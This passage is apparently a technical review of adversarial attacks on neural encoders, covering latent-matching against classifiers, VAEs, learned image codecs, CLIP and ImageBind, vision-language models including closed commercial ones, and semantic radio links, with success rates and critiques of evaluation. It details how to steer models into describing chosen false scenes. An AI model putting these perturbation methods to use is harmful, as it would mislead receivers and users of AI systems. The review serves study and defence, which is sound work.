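In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) altered a source photograph until an internal layer of a deep neural network classifier produced similar values for it and for a "guide" photograph. Most earlier attacks had targeted the classifier's output label. The main network took in 154,587 pixel values, and the layer they usually targeted had 4,096 numbers. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 10 levels out of 255.

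At this cap, the distance between the two codes fell to 12% of its original value on average. The altered picture's code was often closer to the guide's code than any other image's code was. The attack did not use labels, but in a test with 100 random pairs, the network assigned the guide's label to the altered picture in 95% of cases and never assigned the source's label. Other networks trained on photographs assigned the guide's label in 97 to 100% of cases.

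Sabour and colleagues also reconstructed images from the numbers in internal layers. Images reconstructed from the higher layers resembled the guide, even though a person looking at the input would still see the source. The codes were statistically similar to those of real photographs resembling the guide, while the codes produced by attacks on the label were not. A detector that looks for unusual codes might therefore miss a latent-matching attack.

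The chosen meaning did not transfer well to other networks, which misclassified 54% of the altered pictures on average, but usually not as the guide's class. The attack also worked less well on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, and in some cases it required changes so large that traces of the guide became visible.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found it easy to construct pairs of images with nearly identical codes but very different content. However, the encoders it studied were parts of classifiers, which don't have to reconstruct images from their codes.

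### Variational autoencoders

The first attacks on models that do rebuild pictures targeted variational autoencoders (VAEs). For each number in the code, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the decoder works from a random sample of this distribution. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make a VAE rebuild a completely different picture by matching the distributions of the altered image (a) and the target (t). They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single number in the code is

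½ [ (σₐ² + (μₐ − μₜ)²)/σₜ² − 1 + ln(σₜ²/σₐ²) ].

The formula divides by σₜ², so a difference in means counts less where the target's code is uncertain. This measure worked better on VAEs than the plain distance between codes, which was good enough for ordinary autoencoders.

*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how someone might use an attack on a variational autoencoder (VAE). A sender and a receiver share a VAE and send codes instead of images to save bandwidth. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but can't tamper with the transmission, so they put an altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender sees a kitten, encodes the picture and sends the code. The receiver's decoder then produces a different image, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. The same could happen to a surveillance system that stores video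 as codes and analyses it later.

Kos and colleagues tested three attacks. In the classifier attack, they trained a small classifier to read the code and perturbed the image until this classifier gave the target label. In the reconstruction attack, they changed the VAE's training loss to compare the decoder's output with the target's reconstruction. This required running the decoder at every step. In the latent attack, they matched the image's code to the target's code. They used the penalty version of each attack, mainly against a VAE-GAN, a VAE with an extra network that trains the decoder to produce realistic images. The code had 50 numbers for handwritten digits (MNIST), 1,024 for photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 2,048 for celebrity faces (CelebA).

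| Attack | Digits: root-mean-square change | Digits: seconds per 1,000 images | House numbers: root-mean-square change | House numbers: seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.120 | 277 | 0.032 | 274 |
| Reconstruction | 0.131 | 734 | 0.043 | 895 |
| Latent | 0.105 | 236 | 0.051 | 242 |

On the digits, the classifier attack almost always fooled the classifier. For nine of the ten target digits, the classifier never gave an altered image its true label, and for the tenth it did so only 2% of the time. Yet many of the rebuilt images still showed the original digit. To check them automatically, Kos and colleagues encoded each rebuilt image again and ran the classifier on the new code. When they tried to turn 1s into 3s, the classifier labeled only 1.6% of the rebuilt images as anything other than 1. When the target was 4, it labeled none of the rebuilt images as 4,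 whatever the original digit, and most of them looked like 5s.

The latent attack did much better. Almost every digit aimed at 0 came out as a 0. But the choice of target mattered a lot. The check never recognised the result as an 8 when the target was the code of one randomly chosen 8, but the success rate was between 12% and 100%, depending on the original digit, when the target was the average code of all the 8s in the training data.

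On house numbers, about 85 of 100 images came out as convincing zeros with the latent attack, compared with about 5 with the reconstruction attack. The classifier attack didn't work there at any setting tested. On faces, the latent and reconstruction attacks both worked, and the reconstruction attack gave slightly better results with slightly smaller changes.

Random noise of a similar size left the rebuilt digits essentially unchanged, so the noise condition holds. The reading condition is more doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the latent attack changed the digits by a root-mean-square average of 27 grey levels and the house numbers by 13, both well above the common cap of 8. Of the twelve altered house numbers that Kos and colleagues show, two look like zeros and two more could be read as either a zero or the original digit. In those four cases, the decoder may be reconstructing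 what the picture shows.

The untargeted latent attack with a penalty on d normally failed to produce a reasonable altered image, because the distance it maximised had no upper limit. A single FGSM step against the reconstruction loss was too weak. It changed the digit in two of 100 images with the VAE-GAN and in none with a plain VAE.

*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes attacks on autoencoders as possible but much harder than attacks on classifiers. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) still ranked latent matching as the most effective attack known. Later work often sets an easier goal. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) uses latent matching alongside a "maximum damage" attack, which pushes the reconstruction as far as possible from the original reconstruction. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders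 in the Latent Space* (2023) perturbs the code directly and counts anything that ruins the reconstructions as a success. One of its targets is an all-black image.

### Learned image codecs

Unlike a VAE trained on digits, which only has to draw digits, a codec has to rebuild any photograph accurately. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker when they study attacks on codecs. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) points out that the design of a standardised codec is public.

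Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, made the first systematic study of codecs at full image resolution. They limited the mean squared change to 0.0001, a root-mean-square change of 0.01 per pixel value, as in the 10,000-pixel example. Within that limit, they maximised the difference between the reconstructions of the clean and altered images. Every codec they tested reduced random noise but amplified the adversarial perturbation. The mean squared difference between the reconstructions was 10 to 113 times as large as that between the inputs, so the typical change per pixel grew by a factor of about 3 to 11.

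The compressed files also got larger, by 4 to 18% for most of the codecs and by 113% for one version of the Cheng2020 codec. A codec saves space by predicting which code values are likely and giving those the shortest bit sequences. The code of an attacked image contains unlikely values, so it needs more bits. Chen and Ma recorded the normal range of each channel of the code over 10,000 training images and found that the codes of attacked images went clearly outside it, especially in channels that natural images hardly use. These codes therefore differ greatly from those of Sabour and colleagues, which looked like the codes of real photographs. This difference helps explain why the decoder produced visible damage instead of a different scene.

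The damage was worse at high quality settings. Chen and Ma attribute this to the codec's coarser rounding at low settings, which removes some of the perturbation along with fine detail. In contrast, Madden and colleagues could produce bitstream collisions only at low settings, where coarse rounding can give two different images the same bits.

JPEG AI, the first international standard for image compression based entirely on neural networks, is also vulnerable. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of its software from 2023 and 2024 with other learned codecs, using six white-box attacks and, as a control, random noise. JPEG AI was relatively robust and introduced the least colour distortion of the codecs tested. Each new version was better than the last in this respect. The simpler of its two operating modes was more robust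 than the more complex one, which compresses images further.

For codecs in general, Kovalev and colleagues found that false colours caused much of the measured loss in quality, and that files grew even when the attack did not target file size. Perturbations transferred especially well between quality settings of the same JPEG AI version, but they also transferred between versions, so an attacker could prepare one on an old version and use it against a newer one. Chen and Ma had found little transfer between different codec designs, although *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a recent review, reports that perturbations computed on a substitute codec can work on an unfamiliar one. The attacks on JPEG AI all targeted quality or file size, so they don't show whether an attacker could make it output a chosen false picture.

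Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Control Your View*, tried to do this with four other codecs. Earlier work had changed the content of a small region or swapped whole images of 28 × 28 pixels. Liang and colleagues wanted to turn one photograph of 768 × 512 pixels into another. Ordinary PGD failed, and their explanation comes from the way codecs work. Near a natural photograph, the codec returns almost exactly what it receives, so

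g(f(x + d)) ≈ x + d.

Where the codec reconstructs images faithfully, the Jacobian of the whole system is close to the identity matrix, so the codec barely amplifies small changes. An attacker who follows the gradient adds a faint copy of the target picture, clipped to the perturbation limit, and the codec reproduces the original photograph with this faint copy on top. To do better, the attacker has to reach a narrow region of inputs where the codec amplifies changes, and then find a point there where the amplified change looks like the target.

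The attack needs large steps to reach the region and small steps to stay in it. In one PGD run with a large fixed step, the cosine similarity between the perturbation and the faint copy peaked at 0.82 after 17 steps and fell to 0.21 by step 500. By then the attack had moved away from the faint copy, but its steps were too large for it to settle on a good picture. With smaller fixed steps, it never moved away. Liang and colleagues solved this by starting with large steps and halving the step size after each fifth of the run.

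Their method produced recognisable versions of the target on all four codecs. With the perturbation capped at 0.10, or about 26 grey levels, the results had an average PSNR of 18 to 23 dB relative to the target, or errors of roughly 18 to 31 levels. The attack took 500 to 1,500 steps on one codec and mostly thousands or tens of thousands on the others, while untargeted attacks usually take tens to hundreds. It was also sensitive to the random starting point, and a single image could take nearly as much computation as training a small model.

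The attack is not very stealthy. Its default cap of 0.08 is about 20 levels, far above the 8 levels at which people in Redgrave and Czajka's test usually noticed a change. A sender who checked file sizes would also notice, because the compressed files were about 6, 9 and 24 times their normal size on three of the codecs. The fourth codec failed to finish encoding within five minutes.

Liang and colleagues report average similarity to the target, not the share of pictures that a viewer would misread, so their results give no success rate to compare with the 85 in 100 for house numbers. Still, changing an image's meaning is much harder than damaging it. Small perturbations damaged the output of every codec that Chen and Ma tested, but replacing a whole photograph took a much larger perturbation and far more computation, and it has worked on only a few codecs. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for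 Robust Learned Image Compression*, which proposes a defence, considers attackers who want to increase file size, reduce quality or disrupt a task that uses the decoded image. Disrupting a task could still involve a change of meaning, for example if a slightly damaged sign made a detector fail.

### Why encoders have such directions

The oldest of three common explanations is local linearity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, so the effects of many tiny changes add up, as in the 10,000-pixel example.

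Sabour and colleagues tested whether linearity could account for latent matching. They computed the perturbation using a linear approximation of the network around the source photograph, f(x) + Jd. The resulting codes kept at least 80% of their original distance from the guide's code. With the real network and a large enough cap, the distance fell to 50% or less even in early layers. The codec results are consistent with this, since the linear approximation around a natural photograph leads only to the faint copy. Linearity can explain why the first steps of an attack do some damage, but an attacker who wants to reach another picture's code has to use the network's nonlinearity.

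A second explanation, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't use. Their best evidence is an experiment summarized in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). If researchers perturb training images towards a wrong class and label them with that class, a network trained on them still learns to classify clean images correctly, so the perturbations must contain useful information about the classes. This explanation suits encoders trained with labels or captions, but it is harder to apply to an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input rather than predict an answer.

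The newest explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share dimensions, so their directions overlap. If h is the internal code, vⱼ is the direction for feature j and aⱼ is how active that feature is, the network reads

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. In ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many at the same time. If 50 features each overlap with "speed limit" by 0.1, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.2, the reading for "speed limit" rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0 even though nothing in the picture looks like a speed-limit sign.

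Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that identified which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. They could calculate the correct answer after any perturbation, so they counted an attack only if the correct answer stayed the same. When the encoded representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes, the perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD) closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When it had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

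The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were strongly correlated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangements differed and only 5% transferred.

The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with ten classes and measured how an attack towards one class affected the scores of all the others. When the classes had to share two dimensions, the overlaps predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

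Gorton and Lewis worked with toy autoencoders, which are closer to semantic encoders. Their models compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then rebuild them. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. But when the model stored features in opposite pairs, it was less vulnerable than this trend would suggest, so vulnerability depends on more than the amount of superposition.

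In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, and only indirectly. They trained a second network to break the classifier's internal codes into separate features. It did this more accurately for robust classifiers, as one would expect if those contain less superposition. They say this makes superposition at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. The second claim goes well beyond the evidence, since they had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and see whether its robustness changed.

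Sabour and colleagues repeated latent matching on an untrained network with random weights. With the perturbation capped at 10 levels, the attack reduced the distance to the guide's code to 26% of its original value for one common type of random weights, and to 12% for orthogonal random weights, the same as in the trained network. A small perturbation can therefore move an encoder's code close to that of another picture even if the encoder has learned nothing. But an untrained network's code has no meaning that a receiver could decode, so learned features may still determine which of these movements change the receiver's output.

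## How attacking an encoder differs from fooling a classifier

An image classifier with 1,000 classes outputs 1,000 scores and picks the class with the highest score. To fool it, an attacker only has to raise one wrong class's score above the rest. Attacking a semantic encoder seems to differ in four ways: the receiver's output is open-ended, the attacker needs an example of the wrong meaning, one altered code can cause errors in several tasks, and the wrong output can be a whole coherent scene. Each difference applies to some systems but not others.

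### Open-ended output

A classifier usually chooses from a fixed set of labels, which gives the attacker a well-defined objective (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). A vision-language model answers in free text, so the attacker aims for a meaning that many different sentences could express. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) notes that most earlier attacks on models that combine images and text dealt with classification, where the attacker can easily read the scores, while a model that answers questions may return only words.

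The main objection is that anyone can attach a classifier to the code, which turns the problem back into classification. With CLIP, this doesn't even take any training. CLIP's text encoder turns each class name into a vector cⱼ, and the picture gets the class whose vector is most similar to its code, a method called zero-shot classification. If z = f(x + d) and all vectors have length 1, an attack aimed at class t succeeds when

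z·cₜ > z·cⱼ for every other class j.

The objection is correct when the receiver only chooses from a list, for example to report which traffic sign a camera saw, because the encoder is then just the lower part of a classifier.

This inequality is too weak a condition for fooling other receivers. Suppose the code of an altered stop sign has a similarity of 0.26 to "speed limit" and 0.25 to "stop sign". The classifier outputs "speed limit", but an image decoder receives a code about equally close to both and may draw neither.

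*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attack on an encoder can fool a classifier but usually fail against an image generator that uses the same codes. The paper tested ImageBind, which encodes pictures, sounds and text into one shared space. The code of an ordinary photograph has an average similarity of only 0.29 to the code of its own label, so a similarity of about that size can be enough for a wrong label to win. One attack that stopped at a similarity of 0.26 to the target fooled the zero-shot classifier on 98% of pictures, but the generator almost never produced the target. When the attack ran longer, the similarity rose to 0.37 and the generator produced the target in 38% of cases.

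*GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) measured the same loss of attack success for captions. The attack perturbed 350 photographs so that their CLIP codes approached the code of a sentence naming a random wrong class. It used the encoder's weights but no information about the systems that would later use the codes. The zero-shot classifier chose the target class for every photograph, but two captioning models given the same codes conveyed the target in only 57.4% and 64.9% of cases.

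Even those figures were obtained under lenient conditions. A caption counted as a success if the target was among the ten classes, out of 1,000, that best matched it, which makes the captioning test a loose form of classification. Captions of unaltered pictures passed it about 2% of the time. The perturbation budget was 32 grey levels, four times the common cap.

Testing with a classifier attached to the code can also hide differences between attacks. CLIP places pictures and sentences in separate regions of its code space, even when they match. An attack that only tries to match a sentence's code pulls the picture's code towards the sentence region. Sawai and Zhou added a term to the loss that keeps the picture's code on the picture side. This raised the attack's success from 44.0% to 57.4% with one captioning model and from 55.7% to 64.9% with the other, while its success on classification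 stayed at 100%.

The attack also succeeded more often against a captioning model trained on sentence codes when the altered code was in the picture region (72.0%) than when it was in the sentence region (57.4%). So even if captioning models trained on picture codes can't process codes from the sentence region, that can't fully explain the difference.

Attacks designed for classification lose much of their effect when other receivers use the code. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) optimised visible printed logos to fool zero-shot classification, then gave the same pictures to captioning models. The target appeared as an object in the captions for about 30% of ordinary pictures and 41% of infrared ones. Kos and colleagues' classifier attack had a similar weakness, since many of the reconstructed digits did not change.

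Reducing the problem to classification also requires a list of labels written in advance. If the labels only name objects, such as "car", an attack that moves the car from the left lane to the right would leave the label unchanged. Classifying the receiver's output, g(f(x + d)), gives the right test for one chosen question. But a gradient-based attacker must then backpropagate through g as well as f, and start again for every new question.

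Matching the target's whole code is a stronger goal than matching its label. If f(x + d) equals f(xₜ), then every receiver, including every classifier, treats the altered picture exactly as it treats the target. Matching the label doesn't guarantee matching the code, because very different codes can get the same label.

### Whether the attacker needs an example

An attack on a classifier only needs the name of the wrong class, but a latent-matching attack needs a target input xₜ. This requirement is easy to meet for photographs, because an attacker can make xₜ with an image generator. CrossFire, an earlier attack that Sawai and Zhou compare with their own method, generates an image this way when the target is a sentence.

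If an encoder has a shared space for pictures and text, the attacker doesn't need an example picture of the target. The attacker encodes a sentence instead and alters the picture so that its code moves towards the sentence's code. Zhang, Jha and colleagues did this with thermal images of street scenes and the sentence "A criminal with a gun". A language model then described the images from their codes. A second model judged about two thirds of the descriptions of altered images unsafe, and none of the descriptions of unaltered ones. The attack can work even if no picture exists of what the sentence describes, and even if the application under attack doesn't accept text.

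The difference therefore remains mainly for encoders that have no paired text encoder, including image codecs, variational autoencoders and most encoders used in radio links. A picture also specifies more than a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", which leaves the breed, pose and background open. The code of a particular photograph contains at least some of these details, so an attacker who wants the receiver to rebuild a particular scene still needs an image of it.

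An untargeted attacker needs neither an example nor a label. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports a label-free attack that changed image classifiers' answers in about 98% of cases at a cap of 2 levels. FGSM and PGD, which used the labels, succeeded in over 99%.

### One altered code and many tasks

Training a large vision encoder is expensive, so developers often take a ready-made one, leave its weights unchanged and build different systems on top. An attacker who knows the encoder could mislead all of these systems without knowing what they do.

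Silva and colleagues tested this with CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. Their attack pushes the code away from its original value and disrupts attention, which sets how much each patch of the picture draws on the others. With changes capped at 8 levels, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell to 0%. A captioning model's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 1.29 to 0.07. With DINOv2, the overlap between predicted and true object outlines fell from 0.42 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

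Attacking the encoder did less damage to depth estimates. It raised the error from 0.49 to 1.46, while an attack designed for depth estimation raised it to 2.60. The best way to attack the encoder also depended on the task. Moving the code was more damaging to classification, while disrupting attention was more damaging to captions, outlines and depth. So an attacker can do harm without knowing the task, but knowing it would often let them do more.

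A smaller budget weakens the effect on language tasks. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked the vision encoder of PaliGemma, a vision-language model, at a cap of 3 levels. They pushed the code away from its original direction without using the questions the model would have to answer.

| Task | Clean pictures | PGD | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, % correct | 95.9 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
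| Counting questions, % correct | 72.7 | 50.3 | 32.4 |
| Other questions, % correct | 77.1 | 51.8 | 32.7 |

Guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right, so even the strongest attack left the model some useful information. Blurring the pictures before encoding brought yes/no accuracy under PGD back to 90.5%, but cut accuracy on counting questions about clean pictures to 56.9%.

One altered code can damage many tasks at once, but making them all produce the same chosen meaning is much harder. Sawai and Zhou perturbed 100 photographs until their ImageBind codes had a similarity of 0.5 to the target sentence, then passed the codes to four systems. The zero-shot classifier chose the target every time. By the lenient top-ten test, an image generator produced the target in 82% of cases and a captioning model in 49%. A search system returned a picture of the target class first in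 45% of cases.

### Coherent errors

A fooled classifier outputs a wrong label, while a fooled vision-language model can describe an entire scene that isn't there. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models described a perturbed image of a panda as a dog and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. When the original image showed a bird and the target was a pair of scissors, the descriptions only drifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

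A fluent description is poor evidence that the attacker controls the meaning, because a language model writes fluent sentences about almost any code. Silva and colleagues' attack had no target, yet the captions included "a bunch of grapes in a glass of water" and a woman with a flower in her hair. The original photographs showed skiing, doughnuts and meals. An image decoder is less likely to turn an altered code into a clean result, and Chen and Ma's attacks on codecs produced visible damage.

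The false scene is also fragile. Sawai and Zhou made small edits to their pictures, such as blurring, flipping or JPEG compression, and compared the codes before and after. The average similarity was 0.91 for clean pictures and 0.38 for attacked ones. A receiver with access to the picture could encode a slightly edited copy and suspect an attack if the two codes differed greatly.

An attacker can prepare for some of these edits. In Zhang, Jha and colleagues' test with ImageBind, JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate against the zero-shot classifier from 100% to 5%. When they included an approximation of JPEG in the attack's calculations, the success rate was 88% despite the compression.

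### Attacking only the vision encoder

The vision encoder is often a small part of a vision-language model, so attacking it takes little compute. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked only the encoder in four open models. The encoder makes up 1.6% of the parameters in FastVLM-7B, 10% in Phi-3.5-Vision, 14% in Granite-Vision-3.2-2B and 18% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

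The experiment paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with 1,000 target photographs and ran 50 iterations of a gradient attack on each pair. The targeted version was a latent-matching attack, and the untargeted version used the same source photographs without the targets. Each model then described each altered photograph in one sentence, and a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether the description matched the target or differed from the original description.

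| Model | Targeted, cap 0.05 | Targeted, cap 0.10 | Targeted, cap 0.20 | Untargeted, all caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.4–99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7–97.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0–97.1% |

Attacking the encoder alone took much less computation. For Qwen2.5-VL, making an altered picture this way took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes.

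The two goals differ so much partly because a targeted attacker has to reach one particular code, which in a vision-language model has many coordinates. A common encoder, ViT-B/16, cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches and outputs 768 numbers for each, or 150,528 in total, which is exactly the number of pixel values in the picture. To match the whole code, an attacker has to get all these numbers nearly right by making small changes to the pixel values. To match a class name in CLIP, the attacker only has to turn one summary vector of a few hundred numbers in roughly the right direction. This helps explain why targeted attacks on zero-shot classifiers reach 100% success when the attacker has the weights.

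The targeted figures may also be low because the attack was weak. It ran for only 50 iterations, whereas Sawai and Zhou allowed up to 7,500. Quadrupling the cap on perturbation size hardly helped against three of the four models, which suggests that something else limited the attack. The untargeted attack changed Phi-3.5-Vision's descriptions at least 93% of the time, so it is safer to conclude that this particular targeted attack could not steer the model than to call it highly robust, as Zini and colleagues do.

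Zini and colleagues report no test of the judge on unaltered or randomly noised pictures, which is a more serious problem for the untargeted figures. Two descriptions of the same clean photograph can emphasise different things, and a strict judge might mark them as different. Random noise at even the smallest cap, 0.05 (about 13 grey levels), might also change some descriptions. Without these controls, it is unclear how much of the 93% or more is due to the attack, and the noise condition in the definition of an evasion attack remains untested.

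The missing control matters less for most of the targeted results, since descriptions of two random photographs seldom match. It does matter for Phi-3.5-Vision, because a success rate of 1.6 to 2.0% could be due entirely to chance matches and errors by the judge.

### Transfer to closed commercial models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models. An attacker can instead perturb a picture until several open encoders all give it a code similar to the target's:

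maximise (1/M) Σ sim(fᵢ(x + d), fᵢ(xₜ)), subject to ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the M open encoders and sim is the similarity between two codes. Using several encoders is meant to help the perturbation transfer.

The newest measurements are from *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers trained a small network on 50,400 pairs of pictures to predict a good starting perturbation. They then used an existing attack, PRAFAttack, to refine that perturbation for 300 steps on five open encoders, three of them versions of CLIP, with changes capped at 16 levels. Each test set had 1,000 pairs, and the ObjectNet pictures came from outside the training data.

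| Closed model | ImageNet, random start | ImageNet, learned start | ObjectNet, learned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% | 50.7% | 36.1% |

These are targeted successes, so transfer to current commercial models is a real possibility, but the criterion for success is loose. The attacked model describes the altered picture and the target picture in one short sentence each, and a language model rates the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 counts as success, and the rater is instructed to give 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the same subject but missing details. Shahgir and colleagues also turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set it low, so the results don't show whether a model that reasoned for longer would detect the mistake.

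Jia and colleagues tested a different attack in August 2026, with the same cap and the same five encoders. It succeeded in 56 to 61% of cases on three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% on Claude Opus 5 and 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. These rates are higher than the November figures, but the pictures, the attack and the judge were different, so the difference doesn't show that the later models are more robust.

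Jia and colleagues' own tests allow a better comparison because they also ran the same 1,000 pairs on older models. The attack's success rate fell from 70% on GPT-5.5 to 61% on GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 82% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 76% on Claude Opus 5. But it rose from 78% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, so newer versions are not reliably harder to attack.

Transfer depends heavily on how closely the open encoders resemble the one under attack. In Zhang, Jha and colleagues' tests, perturbations computed on one version of CLIP worked every time on ImageBind, which is built on a similar network, but only 1% of the time on AudioCLIP, which is built on a different one. Perturbations computed jointly on two versions of CLIP worked 100% of the time on ImageBind and 90% of the time on AudioCLIP. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports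 a similar pattern in searches that match pictures to captions. About 84% of attacks computed on one CLIP model worked on another, but only 32% worked on ALBEF, a different kind of image-and-text model.

Closed models are harder to attack because the attacker doesn't know which encoder they use. Only 3% of Zhang, Jha and colleagues' perturbations transferred directly to Amazon's Titan encoder. When they refined the perturbations by querying Titan, the success rate rose to 42%, at a cost of about $1.08 per picture.

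When an attack transfers to another model, it is also more likely to destroy the original meaning than to impose the chosen one. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), 67% of altered pictures fooled Claude 3.5, but only 26% made it describe the target.

Processing an image before it reaches the model gives only partial protection. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues on six commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the attack's average success rate from 86% to 80%, and the most effective of six defences lowered it to 59%.

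The measured success rate also depends on the judge. When Shahgir and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with GPT-6.1 Terra to score the same descriptions, average success on six open models rose from 76% to 85% on ImageNet and from 60% to 73% on ObjectNet.

The perturbation budget matters most. In a three-encoder version of the attack, halving the cap from 16 to 8 levels cut success from 69.0% to 25.4%. Even a change of 8 levels is often visible.

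## Attacks at different points of a semantic radio link

A semantic radio link sends the encoder's code from one device to another, which gives an attacker more places to interfere than in a vision-language model. In a vision-language model, the code usually passes from the encoder to the language model inside one computer, so an outsider can only change the picture.

### Points of entry

*Is Semantic Communications Secure?* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a camera that sends pictures to a security centre, where a classifier looks for intruders. An attacker could put a small object in front of the camera. This requires no access to any device, but the object has to work in changing light and from different angles. An attacker who wants to set individual pixel values has to reach the image file before the camera encodes it. *AI Driven Semantic Protocol Attacks on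 6G* (Tahenni, Ahmed Ouameur and colleagues) models this attacker as a man in the middle, someone who secretly alters data on its way to the encoder. In both cases, anyone who looks at the picture may notice the change.

The next place is inside the encoder, which processes the picture layer by layer. If f₁ stands for the first layers and f₂ for the rest, then f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). Someone who controls software on the camera can add d between the two parts, and the receiver then outputs

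g(f₂(f₁(x) + d)).

No person looks at these numbers, so nobody would see the change.

Over the air, the attacker needs no access to the camera at all, only a transmitter within range. But the perturbation travels to the receiver along its own path:

r = |h|z + hₐd + w

Here hₐ describes how that path weakens and delays the attacker's signal. Each number in d is meant for a particular number in z, so a signal that arrives one symbol late puts every number in the wrong place. The attacker must also match the phase of the radio wave. To a first approximation, a phase error of 60 degrees halves the perturbation's effect, because cos 60° = 0.5. At 90 degrees the effect disappears, and at 180 degrees the perturbation pushes the decoder away from the intended error.

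The strength of the attacker's signal at the receiver also depends on distance. Suppose the attacker transmits with a tenth of the camera's power but is four times closer to the receiver. In open space, power falls with the square of distance, so the attacker's signal arrives 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 times as strong as the camera's. *DeepGuard* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly tested attacks on DeepJSCC in simulation, and that a key obstacle to real attacks is that the attacker doesn't know how strong the camera's signal is at the receiver.

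Many simulations leave out the attacker's path to the receiver. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 earlier studies of attacks on wireless autoencoders and related systems, only four of which model this path. It models the path too, but assumes as a worst case that the attackers are synchronised with the link and have detailed information about it. The path can determine whether an attack works. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), a perturbation computed for one receiver did not work on another because the signal reached them differently, but a perturbation computed jointly for all the paths fooled every receiver.

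Some researchers have tried to overcome these obstacles. *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) presents attacks that cope with missing synchronisation and channel effects. *Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues) presents perturbations that work whatever type of content the link carries, and tests them on software-defined radios. Over-the-air attacks are therefore not purely hypothetical, but most published success rates come from simulations that make the attacker's task much easier.

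### An early demonstration on handwritten digits

*DeepGuard* describes an early 2022 paper by Qiyu Hu and colleagues as the first study of adversarial perturbations in DeepJSCC. Later that year, Sagduyu and colleagues attacked the image and the radio signal of the same system, first separately and then together.

They used almost the same digit link and training loss as in their backdoor study. They set the threshold for the classifier penalty to the classifier's loss on clean digits that have not passed through the channel.

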